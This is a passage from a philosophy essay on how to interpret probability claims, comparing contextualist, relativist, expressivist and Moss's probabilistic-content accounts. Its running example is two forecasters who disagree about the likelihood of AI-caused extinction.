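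MacFarlane discusses a similar worry about a parent who says, early in a pregnancy, that the baby might be a boy and might be a girl. She knows that in about nine months this will be false and she will have to retract it. He replies that expecting to reject a proposition later does not always make it irrational to believe now. At noon John can believe that Sally is sitting, although he knows he will reject that proposition at midnight, when she is asleep in bed. His belief would be irrational only if he expected to discover that it had not been true at noon. For relativists, the corresponding mistake is to believe something that one expects to find was untrue as assessed from the context in which one believed it, and Ana does not expect this.

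That avoids calling Ana irrational, but only by letting her disregard the judgment of her later self, who is better informed. In *Disagreement and Attitudinal Relativism*, Spencer (2016) tries to keep both reversibility and the invariantist account of disagreement by adopting a non-standard theory of belief and other attitudes. Ross and Schroeder's response, *On Losing Disagreements*, restates that invariantists can make sense of reversibility only by giving up the claims about disagreement that were supposed to favour their view over contextualism.

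### Right from one position, wrong from another

According to relativism, Ana's figure is accurate when assessed from her position but inaccurate when assessed from Ben's, and Ben's figure is accurate from his position but inaccurate from hers. This assumes that each has correctly worked out what their own information supports.

The logician Gottlob Frege argued that a view of this kind would abolish disagreement, because if a thing were true only for those who held it to be true, different people's opinions could not contradict each other. MacFarlane replies that every judgement is made from some position, and that from any one position at most one of the two figures is accurate. Ana's and Ben's assertions therefore meet his condition, preclusion of joint accuracy. Anyone considering their dispute can truly say that at least one of them is wrong, although not everyone will mean the same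 one. Contextualists who assign each forecaster their own information cannot explain this.

The dispute still lacks what MacFarlane calls preclusion of joint reflexive accuracy. Disputes about the age of the earth have this feature, which means that the two people's claims cannot both be accurate, even when each is assessed from the position of the person who made it. He thinks that disputes about taste lack it too, and that they should. Two people who disagree about whether licorice is tasty contradict each other, but neither has broken a rule of assertion. Some relativists call this "faultless disagreement", a phrase MacFarlane avoids because both words are ambiguous.

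If Ana and Ben's figures differ because they have seen different evidence, they are better placed than people arguing over licorice. Ben can show Ana his evidence, as people do to settle questions of fact, and if it lowers her figure, she will have to retract the 20 percent. But the opponents in the 2023 collaboration were still far apart after weeks of exchanging evidence. If Ana and Ben reach that stage, and the same evidence rationally permits both figures, neither has broken either of MacFarlane's rules. He considered a third rule, permitting people to reject one another's assertions, but decided he didn't need it. In his system, Ben's "No" therefore puts Ana under no obligation unless it changes her information. Both can accept that her figure is true from her position and false from his, and neither has any reason to change their figure.

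## Expressivism: stating a probability without describing anything

Contextualists and relativists agree that Ana's statement is true or false once we know whose information to judge it by. Yalcin thinks Ana is instead expressing a credence of 20 percent and inviting Ben to share it. On this view, her statement is neither true nor false, so we don't need to decide whose information matters. The evidence for this view comes mostly from sentences that sound incoherent.

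### Epistemic contradictions

"It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds like a contradiction. So does "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", an example of what philosophers call Moore's paradox, even though it can rain without the speaker knowing. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it, so the speaker claims knowledge and then disclaims it. The "might" sentence could be explained in the same way if saying "it might not be raining" implies that the speaker does not know that it is.

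But only the Moore sentence still makes sense after "suppose". We can easily suppose that it is not raining but the speaker thinks it is, whereas nobody knows how to suppose that it is not raining and it is likely that it is raining. Conditionals show the same contrast. "If the rain has stopped without Ana's noticing, Ana is ignorant of something" is plainly true. "If it is raining and it might not be raining, then it is raining" ought to be trivially true, because it only repeats part of what it assumes, but people find it unintelligible. Yalcin calls conjunctions such as "It is not raining and it might be raining" epistemic contradictions, and finds that "likely" and "probably" produce them too.

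A theory on which "likely" describes someone's evidence does not predict this. On such a theory, "It is likely that it is raining" is true in a possible world if the relevant people's evidence in that world supports rain. In some worlds it is dry but they have misleading evidence, perhaps because a colleague has just come in with a wet umbrella. Both halves of the conjunction are true in those worlds, so we should be able to suppose the conjunction by imagining one of them. This holds whether the relevant people are the speaker, her listeners or every meteorologist alive, because any of them could have misleading evidence.

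We also can't just call the two halves incompatible. If "It is not raining" and "It is likely that it is raining" could never be true together, then by ordinary logic it would be raining whenever rain was likely. The problem is worse with numerical probabilities. Supposing that AI will cause extinction and is 20 percent likely to do so is as hard as supposing that it won't and is 20 percent likely to. If both conjunctions were contradictions in the ordinary sense, Ana's statement would imply both that extinction will happen and that it won't.

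### Truth at a point and acceptance by a state

Yalcin starts, like MacFarlane, by making the truth of a probability statement relative to an information state, an idea he partly credits to MacFarlane's early work. He evaluates every sentence relative to a possible world and a probability space. The space divides the possible worlds into alternatives, marks some of them as live, and distributes a total probability of 1 over the live ones. If the space does not separate worlds with extinction from worlds without it, it assigns extinction no probability, not even zero. Such a space could represent someone who has never considered the question.

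The clauses for three kinds of sentence are:

- "AI causes extinction" is true at a world and a space if and only if AI causes extinction in that world.
- "Probably S" is true at a world and a space if and only if the space gives S a probability greater than 1/2.
- "It is n percent likely that S" is true at a world and a space if and only if the space gives S a probability of n/100.

The clause for percentages is a simple extension of Yalcin's clause for "probably". The world and the space vary independently. In the older approach, relational semantics, the relevant evidence is what people know in the world in question. Here the information is specified separately, and nobody in that world needs to have it. For "might", which needs no numbers, the information can be just a set of worlds, and "It might be that S" is true if S holds in at least one of them. Yalcin calls this domain semantics,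 because the set is the domain of worlds that "might" ranges over.

He then defines an information state as accepting a sentence if and only if the sentence is true at every live world in the state, when evaluated using that state's own probabilities. To suppose something is to be in a state of supposition that accepts it.

Suppose an information state has just two live worlds. AI causes extinction in one, which has a weight of 0.2, and humanity survives in the other, which has a weight of 0.8.

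| Sentence | At the extinction world | At the survival world | Does the state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not cause extinction | False | True | No |
| It is 20 percent likely that AI will cause extinction | True | True | Yes |
| AI will not cause extinction and it is 20 percent likely that it will | False | True | No |

The conjunction is true at the survival world, so its halves are compatible in the ordinary sense, and "20 percent likely" does not imply that extinction will happen. But no state can accept the conjunction. A state that accepts the first half has no live worlds with extinction, so it gives extinction a probability of 0, while the second half requires 0.2. This is why we cannot suppose both when asked to. If we replace the second half with "Ana's credence in extinction is 20 percent", the difficulty disappears, because a state accepts the new conjunction if humanity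 survives and Ana has that credence in all its live worlds.

Reports of what others think also favour these clauses. When a guard dog called Fido runs downstairs after a noise, his owner can explain that Fido thinks there might be an intruder. On the relational theory, this report attributes to Fido a belief about what his own beliefs leave open, which is implausible for a dog. Yalcin's theory avoids this because it counts the report as true if Fido's beliefs leave open the possibility of an intruder, even if he can't think about his beliefs.

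The semantics also affects which inferences are valid. Yalcin favours informational consequence, on which a conclusion follows from some premises if every state that accepts the premises accepts the conclusion. On this definition, it follows from "AI will not cause extinction" that extinction is not 20 percent likely. Classical logic would then let us infer, by contraposition, from "Extinction is 20 percent likely" that AI will cause extinction. With informational consequence we have to give up contraposition, because Ana's state accepts the figure but leaves open whether extinction will happen. We could keep classical logic by defining consequence as the preservation of truth in a context, but then we would need to know which information each context supplies, and contextualists disagree about that.

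### What the speaker does with the sentence

These clauses do not specify what Ana is doing when she gives her figure. A relativist can adopt them and add that her assertion is accurate or inaccurate relative to each assessor. *Bayesian Expressivism* therefore treats expressivism as mainly a thesis about how people use some part of language, which then constrains the semantics.

The thesis about probability is credal expressivism, which takes the probability spaces to be idealised models of people's credences. Yalcin adapts an example of Gibbard's in which Cleopatra says that Antony's fleet probably outnumbers the enemy's. Her sentence picks out the spaces that give a probability above one half to the proposition that Antony's fleet is larger, and one of those spaces models her own credences. She expresses her credence in that proposition without saying that she has it, and the only proposition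 involved is about the size of the fleets.

Cleopatra is also trying to influence her listeners. Yalcin suggests representing what people in a conversation jointly take for granted as a set of probability spaces. If Ana and Ben have not yet agreed on anything about extinction, the set includes a space for every probability of extinction from 0 to 1. When Ana says that extinction is 20 percent likely, she proposes keeping only the spaces that give it a probability of 0.2. Ben declines and answers "1 percent", which proposes keeping only those that give it 0.01. They cannot adopt both proposals, because no space would be left. In Rudin's contextualist theory, Ana makes much the same proposal, but her sentence also describes her own information, which credal expressivists deny.

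Ana and Ben therefore disagree about which credence to adopt. This explains why Ana can state a probability before hearing Ben's evidence, since she makes no claim about what she and Ben know between them. It also explains why Ben's "No" is not about her mind. Similarly, if two people are planning a journey and one says "Let's take the train" and the other says "No, let's fly", they disagree, but neither has described anything incorrectly.

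However, travelling companions have to settle on one plan, while Ana and Ben can go their separate ways without changing their credences. Someone who reads Ana's figure years later can also disagree with it, even though she has proposed nothing to them. To explain such disagreements, the expressivist has to rely on the credences themselves. One person could not hold both at once, but that does not imply that anyone is wrong.

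The same clauses work if the probabilities are evidential, meaning that they measure how strongly a body of information supports each hypothesis. On the credal reading, Ana is 20 percent confident that AI will cause extinction. On the evidential reading, she accepts a body of information that gives extinction a probability of 20 percent, so the figure is part of what she accepts, not a measure of how strongly she accepts it. The evidential reading suits attitudes that do not come in degrees, such as supposing. If Ben says "Suppose for the sake of argument that extinction is 20 percent likely", he and Ana can both fully suppose this without either being 20 percent confident of anything. Yalcin suggests that each reading may be right for a different part of our talk about probability, but leaves open how they would fit together.

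### Figures that sound like findings

The claim that Cheerios may reduce the risk of heart disease sounds like a discovery, which is hard to explain on a theory where "may" expresses only what the speaker leaves open. Yalcin answers that people in such conversations aim to match what the experts know, so they judge the claim by whether the experts' knowledge leaves the benefit open. Such claims are harder to make, because the speaker's own ignorance is not enough to entitle her to say "may". This also explains how someone can say that she does not know whether ozone depletion might be the cause of the late Antarctic spring, a question she could answer just by thinking about it if "might" concerned only her own state of mind.

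Suppose a panel of experts writes in a report, "Human extinction from AI by 2100 is 5 percent likely". Readers will probably treat the figure as they treat the claim about Cheerios, and try to match their own assumptions to what the experts know. This gives Dev, who had put the risk at 1 percent, a reason to raise his figure that he would not have if a stranger on a train had said the same thing. Critics can also object that the experts' knowledge does not support 5 percent. The sentence still need not describe the experts, because their knowledge is the standard that people in the conversation are trying to match.

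This works only if the experts' knowledge supports a particular figure. Experts can share a great deal of knowledge that doesn't support 5 percent over 1 or 20 percent as the probability of extinction. If the panel's 5 percent is the median of its members' answers, it may not be something they know, or even a credence most of them hold. In that case, readers who treat the figure as a finding are trying to match expert knowledge that does not exist. "The median of our members' credences is 5 percent" would be an ordinary description of the panel, which readers could check.

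Yalcin allows for other standards, such as a specific body of evidence or what people could learn in ideal conditions. Two readers who apply different standards to the same report could therefore judge its figure differently, and the sentence stating the figure doesn't specify which standard to use.

### Beliefs with "or" in them

Expressivists explain what a sentence means by saying what it is to believe it. The Frege-Geach problem is that they have to do this for complex sentences as well as simple ones. This is difficult because beliefs do not combine as truth conditions do. "P or Q" is true whenever P is true or Q is true, but a detective can believe that the butler or the gardener did it without believing either that the butler did or that the gardener did.

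Schroeder (2011), in *Attitudes and Epistemics*, argues that Yalcin's semantics goes wrong when one half of an "or" sentence contains a word like "probably". In his example, Shieva is struggling with a paper. She says that if she hasn't finished it by morning, she will ask her magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether to give up, and do what it says. Most of its answers are positive. The next day her friend, who thinks it 50 percent likely that she finished, concludes that either Shieva finished her paper or she probably gave up.

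The friend seems to be reasoning well. But suppose that 80 percent of the toy's answers are positive. The friend's credence that Shieva gave up should then be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so "She probably gave up" is false at every live world in the friend's state. That state can therefore accept the whole sentence only if Shieva finished in every live world, and she did not finish in half of them by weight. The same difficulty arises with Ana. She thinks superintelligence is 50 percent likely to arrive by 2100 and that extinction, which could not happen without it, is 40 percent likely if superintelligence arrives. She might well say, "Either superintelligence will not arrive by 2100 or extinction is 40 percent likely." Her state does not accept this, because it gives extinction a probability of 20 percent and does not rule out superintelligence.

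Schroeder points out a complication that helps Yalcin. Ana thinks extinction is 20 percent likely, not 40, so if she believed that sentence, she could draw the absurd conclusion that superintelligence will not arrive. Either she does not believe the sentence as it stands, or we cannot always infer P from "P or Q" and "not Q", a rule few philosophers want to give up.

But it is hard to say what else Ana could believe. If we move "probably" to the front, Shieva's friend is saying "Probably, either she finished or she gave up", which is too weak. That would still be true if only 20 percent of the toy's answers were positive, since the probability would be 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, but nobody would then say that either she finished or she probably gave up. Schroeder has some sympathy for dynamic theories, in which the first part of a sentence changes the information against which we evaluate the second.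 Ana's "40 percent" would then apply on the assumption that superintelligence does arrive, which is what she seems to mean. The drawback is that "P or Q" and "Q or P" are no longer always equivalent.

Another possible repair starts from Yalcin's (2008) claim in *Modality and Inquiry* that a person's beliefs are relative to a line of inquiry. In a later version of his theory, someone can have different credal states for different questions, so she can believe the whole sentence without believing either half. As Schroeder observes, that makes Ana's beliefs fragmented, which implies a lapse in reflection or rationality, but she does not seem guilty of either.

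Rothschild (2012), in *V-Expressing Credences*, argues that the problem affects any reasonable account of how we report graded judgements, not only expressivism. It arises, for example, for a contextualist who takes "40 percent likely" to be about Ana's own information. Ana knows that her information makes extinction 20 percent likely, so she could believe her sentence only by believing that superintelligence will not arrive. Hawke and Steinert-Threlkeld (2020), in *Semantic expressivism for epistemic modals*, take the evidence about "or" as a reason to reform expressivism. They identify the meaning of a sentence with the state of mind it serves to express, without Yalcin's intermediate step of truth at a world and an information state.

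Schroeder also gives an example without "or". Mary tells Kim that her son Jack must have a girlfriend, because there was lipstick on his collar. Kim later forgets which of Mary's three sons it was, but remembers that one of them must have a girlfriend. On Yalcin's semantics, Kim could believe this only if there were a particular son she believed must have one. Similarly, an analyst who has forgotten which of three companies it was may remember that one of them will probably have a serious accident, without thinking an accident probable at any particular one. A repair that deals only with "or" would not explain these cases.

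### Whether the older semantics can catch up

Yalcin's explanation of the "suppose" sentences depends on his clause for "suppose" as well as his clause for "might". Ninan (2016), in *Relational Semantics and Domain Semantics for Epistemic Modals*, shows that the relational theory explains them equally well if its clause for "suppose" is revised too. In that theory, each world comes with a set of worlds that the evidence there leaves open. Ninan's "suppose" temporarily gives every world the same set, the worlds compatible with what the person is supposing. Someone supposing that it is not raining and might be raining would then need a set of worlds that are all dry but include one where it is raining, which is impossible.

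Mandelkern proves a more general result in *Modality and Expressibility*. It concerns a language that starts with only simple sentences and "might", to which we add any new expressions that take sentences as parts, such as "Alfred supposes that". Relational semantics can give these expressions any logic that domain semantics can, but the reverse is not true. Evidence about how "might" behaves inside larger sentences therefore cannot by itself refute relational semantics in favour of domain semantics. The proof does not cover percentages, but Ninan's method has an obvious counterpart for them, which gives every world the same probability measure.

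This weakens the case for expressivism considerably. Unless "suppose" works in the simplest way, the "suppose" sentences don't rule out the view that "likely" describes someone's evidence. Mandelkern also sees a possible advantage for the domain theory, which is less flexible and so may need fewer special assumptions to fit how people speak. But he notes that the choice between contextualism, relativism and expressivism depends largely on other matters, such as assertion, disagreement and retraction.

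He also describes errors that Yalcin's and Ninan's systems share, two of which he takes from the philosophers Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne. In one example, John sees Mark go into his office and shut the door, but Mark leaves by a secret exit in the floor and goes to the bar. Both systems imply that John knows that Mark might be at the bar, because whatever is true is compatible with what John knows. They also imply that people who believe Barack Obama may have been born in Kenya know that he may have been. Mandelkern shows that each framework can explain the "suppose" sentences with weaker assumptions than Yalcin and Ninan made, so these errors are not a decisive objection to either approach.

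### Error without a proposition

If Ana has not stated a proposition, it is unclear how Ben can call what she said false. Yalcin accepts that we cannot ask whether such a claim is true, only whether accepting it is appropriate given the aims of the conversation. On this view, "That's false" must be a way of refusing to accept Ana's figure. This fits the exchange well enough, since Ben says it because his own credence is 1 percent. But it does not account for the thought that Ana could be wrong even if everyone in the conversation accepted her figure.

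Ana may have that thought herself. Forecasters often say things like "It is 20 percent likely, but it might not be 20 percent likely", meaning that their figure could be wrong. On Yalcin's clauses this is an epistemic contradiction, which means that no state can accept both halves of the sentence. Whether extinction is 20 percent likely depends only on the probability space, so it cannot vary from one live world to another, and "It might not be 20 percent likely" amounts to "It is not 20 percent likely".

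One reply is that Ana changes standards halfway through. She first expresses her credence and then allows that better information, such as the experts' or her own after another year's work, might support a different figure. This interpretation is natural, and Yalcin already needs such changes for the Antarctic example. Ana is harder to interpret if she says she is 70 percent sure that extinction is 20 percent likely. Charlow argues that, given plausible principles about the logic of epistemic modals, degrees of confidence in such claims cannot be probabilities of propositions about what is possible or likely.

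Another response is that a credence is a belief in a proposition after all. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, argue that credences are beliefs about evidential probabilities. Ana's 20 percent would then be a belief about what evidence supports, and it could be mistaken like other beliefs. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) lists several objections to such views. One is Yalcin's evidence about "might" and "likely". Another is that young children and animals seem to be more or less confident of things although they may have no concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci believe they can answer the standard objections by making the view assessment-sensitive, as MacFarlane does. They would then also have to explain which assessor's evidence decides whether Ana is mistaken.

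## Probabilities as what is believed, asserted and known

Buchanan and Dogramaci allow for mistaken credences by treating them as beliefs in propositions about evidence. Sarah Moss also thinks that Ana's 20 percent is something Ana believes and that it can be false, but she doesn't think it is a proposition. A proposition corresponds to a set of possible worlds, whereas what Ana believes corresponds to the set of probability measures that give extinction a probability of 0.2.

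Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, takes the content of a sentence to be a set of probability measures, and her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) extends the idea to knowledge. Such a set is a probabilistic content. If m(E) is the probability that a measure m gives to extinction by 2100, the two forecasters' contents are:

Ana: {m : m(E) = 0.2}

Ben: {m : m(E) = 0.01}

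Believing a content means having credences that belong to the set. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, stresses that this is all that belief requires. Ana needs no opinion about objective chances, frequencies, bodies of evidence or her own mind.

No measure belongs to both sets, so the two contents exclude each other, as two propositions do when no world belongs to both. If one set lies inside another, the first content entails the second. Every measure that gives extinction at least 0.1 also gives it at least 0.01, so "at least 10 percent" entails "at least 1 percent". If Ana had claimed only the first and Ben only the second, Ana would have had to agree with Ben. Even with different figures, both could believe that AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause extinction by 2100, since some measures with m(E) = 0.2 and some with m(E) = 0.01 satisfy that comparison.

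Dorothy Edgington raises the familiar worry about whether animals that lack the concept of probability can have probabilistic beliefs. Moss (2020), in *Replies to Edgington, Pavese, and Campbell-Moore and Konek*, answers that even dogs have them. For example, Fido sits near the children at dinner because he believes they are more likely than the adults to drop food. This is easier to accept if the sets are only a theorist's way of classifying states of mind, as Easwaran (2018) understands them in a review also called *Probabilistic Knowledge*. Fido's credences can then belong to a set even if he has no idea of the set.

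An ordinary sentence such as "AI will not cause extinction" also has a content, the set of measures that give extinction a probability of 0. Ben gives extinction a probability of 1 percent, so strictly speaking he does not believe that sentence. As Easwaran explains, Moss thinks that we usually speak loosely about belief, as we do when we say that a meeting starts at three though it might start a minute later. Ben could loosely say that AI will not cause extinction when the remaining 1 percent doesn't matter, but he could hardly say so in a discussion of AI safety. Loose speech might also explain why nobody would bother to argue over credences of 0.20 and 0.21, although their contents exclude each other, as Ana's and Ben's do.

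### Asserting a probability

Moss keeps Stalnaker's idea that an assertion is a proposal to the other people in the conversation, but makes the proposal about credences. Someone who says that it will probably rain proposes that her listeners have a credence in rain above one half. If they believe her, her belief, her assertion and their new belief have the same content. Moss follows Eric Swanson, whose closely related constraint semantics (2006) treats the content of a sentence as a constraint that listeners' credences normally come to satisfy when they hear the sentence asserted. Yalcin describes Ana's proposal in much the same way, but he doesn't think she has said anything true or false.

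In *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, Greco finds this positive case more convincing than Moss's arguments against her rivals. Bayesians have described people's opinions with probability measures for decades, and people can generally say what they think, so it would be strange if they could not state those opinions directly.

One of Moss's arguments against her rivals uses the example of Liem, who likes green shirts. His father Eric has seen him on 800 days, and he wore green on 500 of them. His friend Madeleine has seen him on only 8 days, and he wore green on 5. Both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green today. Moss says that Eric can say "It is almost certainly the case that Liem is probably wearing green", while Madeleine should say something weaker, such as "It might be probable". "Probably" doesn't seem to refer to objective chance here, because Liem is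 already dressed, so Eric knows that the chance of green is now either 0 or 1 and can't be almost certain that it is high. It doesn't seem to refer to the speaker's own evidence either, because Madeleine knows that her evidence favours green and so could use Eric's sentence too.

*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, an unfinished and hostile critique, denies that such speakers assert anything. In an example Moss adapts from Andy Egan, a criminal in Paris says it is unlikely that James Bond is in London, and an eavesdropper in London answers, "No it's not." The critic changes the criminal's words to "It's .1 likely" and finds that the same answer now sounds wrong, even from someone almost certain that Bond is in London. The critic concludes that a figure is a forecast, which can be more or less accurate but can't be contradicted. That conclusion seems hasty. Ben's "No, it is 1 percent"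 sounds natural, perhaps because he offers another figure in place of Ana's.

### Claims that are only partly about probability

Someone who wakes up after a night of snow might say, "Either the snow ploughs went out or it's likely that there were many accidents." MacFarlane uses this example in his discussion of Moss. He evaluates such sentences at a world together with an information state, so that the claim about the ploughs can depend on the world and the claim about probability can depend on the information state. Moss uses only probability measures, so she adds a silent operator, C for "certain", which turns the first half into "It is certain that the snow ploughs went out".

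At first sight this gives the wrong result, because a speaker can reject both halves of a sentence that she seems quite right to say. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the ploughs went out, and thinks that many accidents are 10 percent likely if they did and 70 percent likely if they did not. She isn't certain that the ploughs went out, and she doesn't think many accidents likely, because her overall probability for them is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4.

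Moss solves this by making "or" depend on a partition, a division of all the possible worlds into groups that do not overlap. The groups are like the possible answers to a question set by the context, which here is whether the ploughs went out. A person believes "S or T" if, whichever answer she learned, she would believe S or believe T. More exactly, m belongs to the content of "S or T" if and only if, for every p in the partition, the result of conditionalising m on p belongs to the content of S or to the content of T.

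| What the speaker learns | Is she certain that the ploughs went out? | Does she think many accidents likely? | Does she accept either half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No (0.5) | No (0.4) | No |
| The ploughs went out | Yes (1) | No (0.1) | Yes |
| The ploughs did not go out | No (0) | Yes (0.7) | Yes |

Both possible answers would lead her to accept one of the halves, so she believes the whole sentence.

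This also accounts for Ana's sentence "Either superintelligence will not arrive by 2100 or extinction is 40 percent likely", which was a problem for Yalcin. She would accept the first half on learning that superintelligence will not arrive, and the second on learning that it will. She now puts extinction at 20 percent, but she still can't infer from this that superintelligence won't arrive, because the second half of her sentence is about the credence she would have after learning that it will, which is 40 percent.

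Moss's account doesn't depend on which half of an "or" sentence comes first, unlike the dynamic theories that Schroeder considered. In Moss's example, Alice rolls a fair die and hides it under a red cup if it shows less than four and under a blue cup if it shows four or more. Someone looking from one cup to the other can say, "Either it is probably even, or less than four." If the die is under the blue cup, it is probably even, because two of the three possible numbers are even.

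Partitions also help make sense of forecasters' doubts about their own figures, which are contradictions under Yalcin's clauses. For Moss, a person believes "It might be that S" if learning one of the answers in the partition would lead her to accept S. Ana's figure is 20 percent, and the investigation would move it to 50 or 5 percent, depending on the result. If the partition consists of those two possible results, she can believe that extinction might be 50 percent likely. Moss agrees that speakers cannot sensibly say sentences such as "It isn't probably John and it might be that it is probably John", but she thinks that either half can be good to say on its own.

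Moss's view requires a more complicated account of "not", "and" and "or". These words need their ordinary meanings in sentences such as "John does not smoke", which would otherwise mean only that nobody is certain that he does. They need different meanings when they apply to claims about probability. Moss admits that some readers may not think the view is worth this added complexity.

### Readings that nobody hears

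MacFarlane calls the use of partitions elegant but objects that it gives sentences meanings they don't have. Suppose a fair die has landed out of sight. An obvious way to partition the possibilities is by which of the six faces came up. If we learned that it was the 4, we would be certain of a 4, so relative to that partition we all believe "It might be probable that the die came up 4". But anyone who hears this sentence takes it to suggest that the die is loaded, even if it begins with "Speaking to the question which of its six sides the die landed on". Likewise, if the question is simply whether extinction will happen, the account implies that Ben believes extinction might be certain, just because he gives it 1 percent.

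He also finds it suspicious that speakers have no ordinary way to state the partition. When "every bottle" is unclear, we can say "every bottle in the fridge", but English has no comparable phrase for "probable relative to this way of dividing up the possibilities". Easwaran, who is much more sympathetic to Moss, thinks the most troubling question her theory leaves open is what determines the partition.

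She could exclude partitions that already settle whether the event in question happened. That would remove the unwanted reading about the 4, since the answer "4" settles whether the die came up 4. However, she needs such partitions elsewhere, for instance to explain why we accept "If the coin landed tails, it is not 50 percent likely that it landed heads". MacFarlane's alternative also has a problem. His semantics makes "It might be probable that Kenny is here" equivalent to "It is probable that Kenny is here", so he has to say that people who hear the first as weaker are making an understandable mistake. But forecasters deliberately say that something "might be probable" to indicate that their figures could change, and it is hard to believe that they are all confused.

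### What it would take to know a probability

Moss also holds that degrees of belief, or credences, can be knowledge in just the same way that full beliefs can. Philosophers who work with credences have traditionally asked only whether they are justified. Pavese (2020), in *Probabilistic Knowledge in Action*, points out that one could accept Moss's claim without accepting that credences have probabilistic contents, or the other way round.

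The rodeo case is meant to show why that isn't enough. Suppose the organisers of a rodeo know that 60 percent of the audience climbed over the fence to avoid paying, and they know nothing about Elwood except that he is in the audience. They are justified in having a credence of 0.6 that he climbed the fence. A civil court requires only that a claim be more likely than not, yet it seems wrong that the organisers could sue Elwood, or anyone else in the audience, on this basis. According to MacFarlane, Moss explains this by saying that the organisers don't know that Elwood is 60 percent likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

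It is less clear why they have to rule this out. According to Easwaran, Moss appeals to a legal or moral duty to consider that a person may differ from the group he belongs to. We have no such duty to a bird, so we can know that a bird is probably yellow because 90 percent of the birds with its call are yellow. Greco thinks this "rule of consideration" explains less than one might hope. People are comfortable convicting someone on direct evidence that could still be misleading, and the rule doesn't tell us when we may disregard the chance of error. He adds that a moral rule is unlikely to help in cases that have nothing to do with wronging anyone. Forecasts of extinction are such a case, since Ana has no duty to treat AI as an individual.

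Suppose, all the same, that a forecaster claims to know that extinction by 2100 is at least 10 percent likely. She needs a credence of at least 0.1, and it has to be justified. She also has to rule out the relevant alternatives on which extinction is less likely than that. Which ones are relevant depends partly on her evidence:

- If she relies on what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, she is in much the same position as the rodeo organisers. She has to rule out that AI, which people design and train, is an exception.
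- If she relies on surveys of AI researchers, she has to rule out that the worried ones were readier to answer, and that their figures have little to do with the actual danger.
- If she relies on the behaviour of present systems, she has to rule out that developers will learn to control later ones.

She would need something like the astronomers' records of asteroid impacts to rule these out. Knowing that the probability is exactly 20 percent would be harder still, because she would also have to exclude 15 and 25 percent. Ben is no better off, because he has to rule out that attempts to control AI will probably fail in order to know that the probability is as low as 1 percent.

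On Greco's account, Moss accepts that an assertion is appropriate only if it expresses knowledge, which limits what forecasters may say. Ana may report that her credence is 20 percent, but she should not assert that there is a 20 percent chance unless she knows it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about false authority would then be partly justified, because someone who asserts that there is a 20 percent chance presents herself as knowing a probability. But the rule seems too strict, since it would forbid most of what people say about the chances of one-off events. A forecaster could comply by making a weaker claim that she does know, perhaps that the chance of extinction is more than one in a million, but that would seldom tell people what they wanted to find out.

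### The unseen coin

People can know only what is true. Philosophers call knowledge "factive" for this reason, and Easwaran considers factivity the biggest worry about probabilistic knowledge. MacFarlane explains it with a coin. Suppose Dev has tested a coin in every possible way, found it fair and tossed it, but has not looked at the result. If anyone ever knows a probability, Dev knows that the coin is 50 percent likely to have landed heads. A sceptic could argue against this as follows:

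1. Either the coin landed heads or it landed tails.
2. If it landed heads, it is not 50 percent likely to have landed heads.
3. If it landed tails, it is not 50 percent likely to have landed heads.
4. So it is not 50 percent likely to have landed heads.

Moss replies that the first premise is ambiguous. Dev is certain that the coin landed heads or tails, but the argument requires him to accept that either it is certain that the coin landed heads or it is certain that it landed tails, and he doesn't. MacFarlane thinks this reply is right.

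*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* restates the argument as two cases, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails. The critic thinks Moss would then have to deny that the two cases cover every possibility, on the grounds that a probability measure giving heads 0.5 is certain of neither. In the critic's view, this would reduce the second premise to the platitude that once we are certain of heads, heads is no longer 50 percent likely. But that may be all the premise meant, in which case Moss loses little by accepting this.

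MacFarlane raises a difficulty that points about "or" can't resolve. Dev is about to look at the coin. He will then be certain of either heads or tails, and in both cases he will know that heads is not 50 percent likely. But whatever is known is true, so he can't both know now that heads is 50 percent likely and know in a minute that it is not. To keep his present claim to knowledge, he has to deny that he will have knowledge when he looks. He can't deny that he will change his mind, though, so he must expect that looking carefully at the coin will give him a false belief. Once he has looked, he will say instead that he never knew the probability was 50 percent.

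Moss's account of truth is deflationary, which means that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it. As Pavese puts her view, for it to be true that rain is likely is just for rain to be likely. Factivity then holds in the sense that anyone who says Dev knows heads to be 50 percent likely must also accept that it is 50 percent likely. Dev can say this of himself before he looks, but not afterwards. In a reply that *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* quotes, Moss writes, "If something is false, then it is not probable". She accepts that if it stays dry tomorrow, a person who said today that it would probably rain was wrong, even if that person's credence matched both the evidence they had and the objective chance.

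The coin is a problem for MacFarlane's relativism too, but he thinks relative truth makes it manageable. Dev's later belief will be false as assessed from his position now but true as assessed from his position then, so he will be following the rules for belief correctly. Moss rejects this response. She allows that a criminal who believes that Bond is probably in London may be justified, but if Bond is elsewhere, the belief is not "true in any sense". MacFarlane doubts that she can even call it justified, because justified beliefs are formed in ways that can be expected to lead to the truth. By Dev's present standards, a method that fits beliefs to what he will see under the cup leads to false beliefs about probability.

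This last step seems too strong. Dev has an excellent reason to trust his later self, whose credence in heads will be 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. But the later credence is better because it is closer to the fact about the coin, not because a probabilistic content is true. The unfinished critique similarly concludes that accuracy should replace truth in any account of probabilistic knowledge.

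Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, grants that the deflationary answer formally works but thinks it leaves Moss without a good reply to arguments from ignorance. According to one such argument, Dev doesn't know that heads was 50 percent likely, because if he did, he could rule out that the coin certainly landed tails, and he can't. Moss answers that this alternative is often irrelevant. But in a passage quoted in *On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be*, she concedes that it becomes relevant when we talk to someone who knows the result, and sometimes when we merely imagine such a person. Ana's position is a little more secure than Dev's because nobody today knows whether AI will cause extinction, but she could still lose her knowledge by imagining a historian in 2101 who knows the outcome. Schimmelpfennig concludes that probabilistic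 knowledge would be rare and unstable at best, and proposes a relativist account of its truth based on objective chances. That account would suit coins better than extinction, since it is doubtful whether extinction has an objective chance.

### Being right by luck

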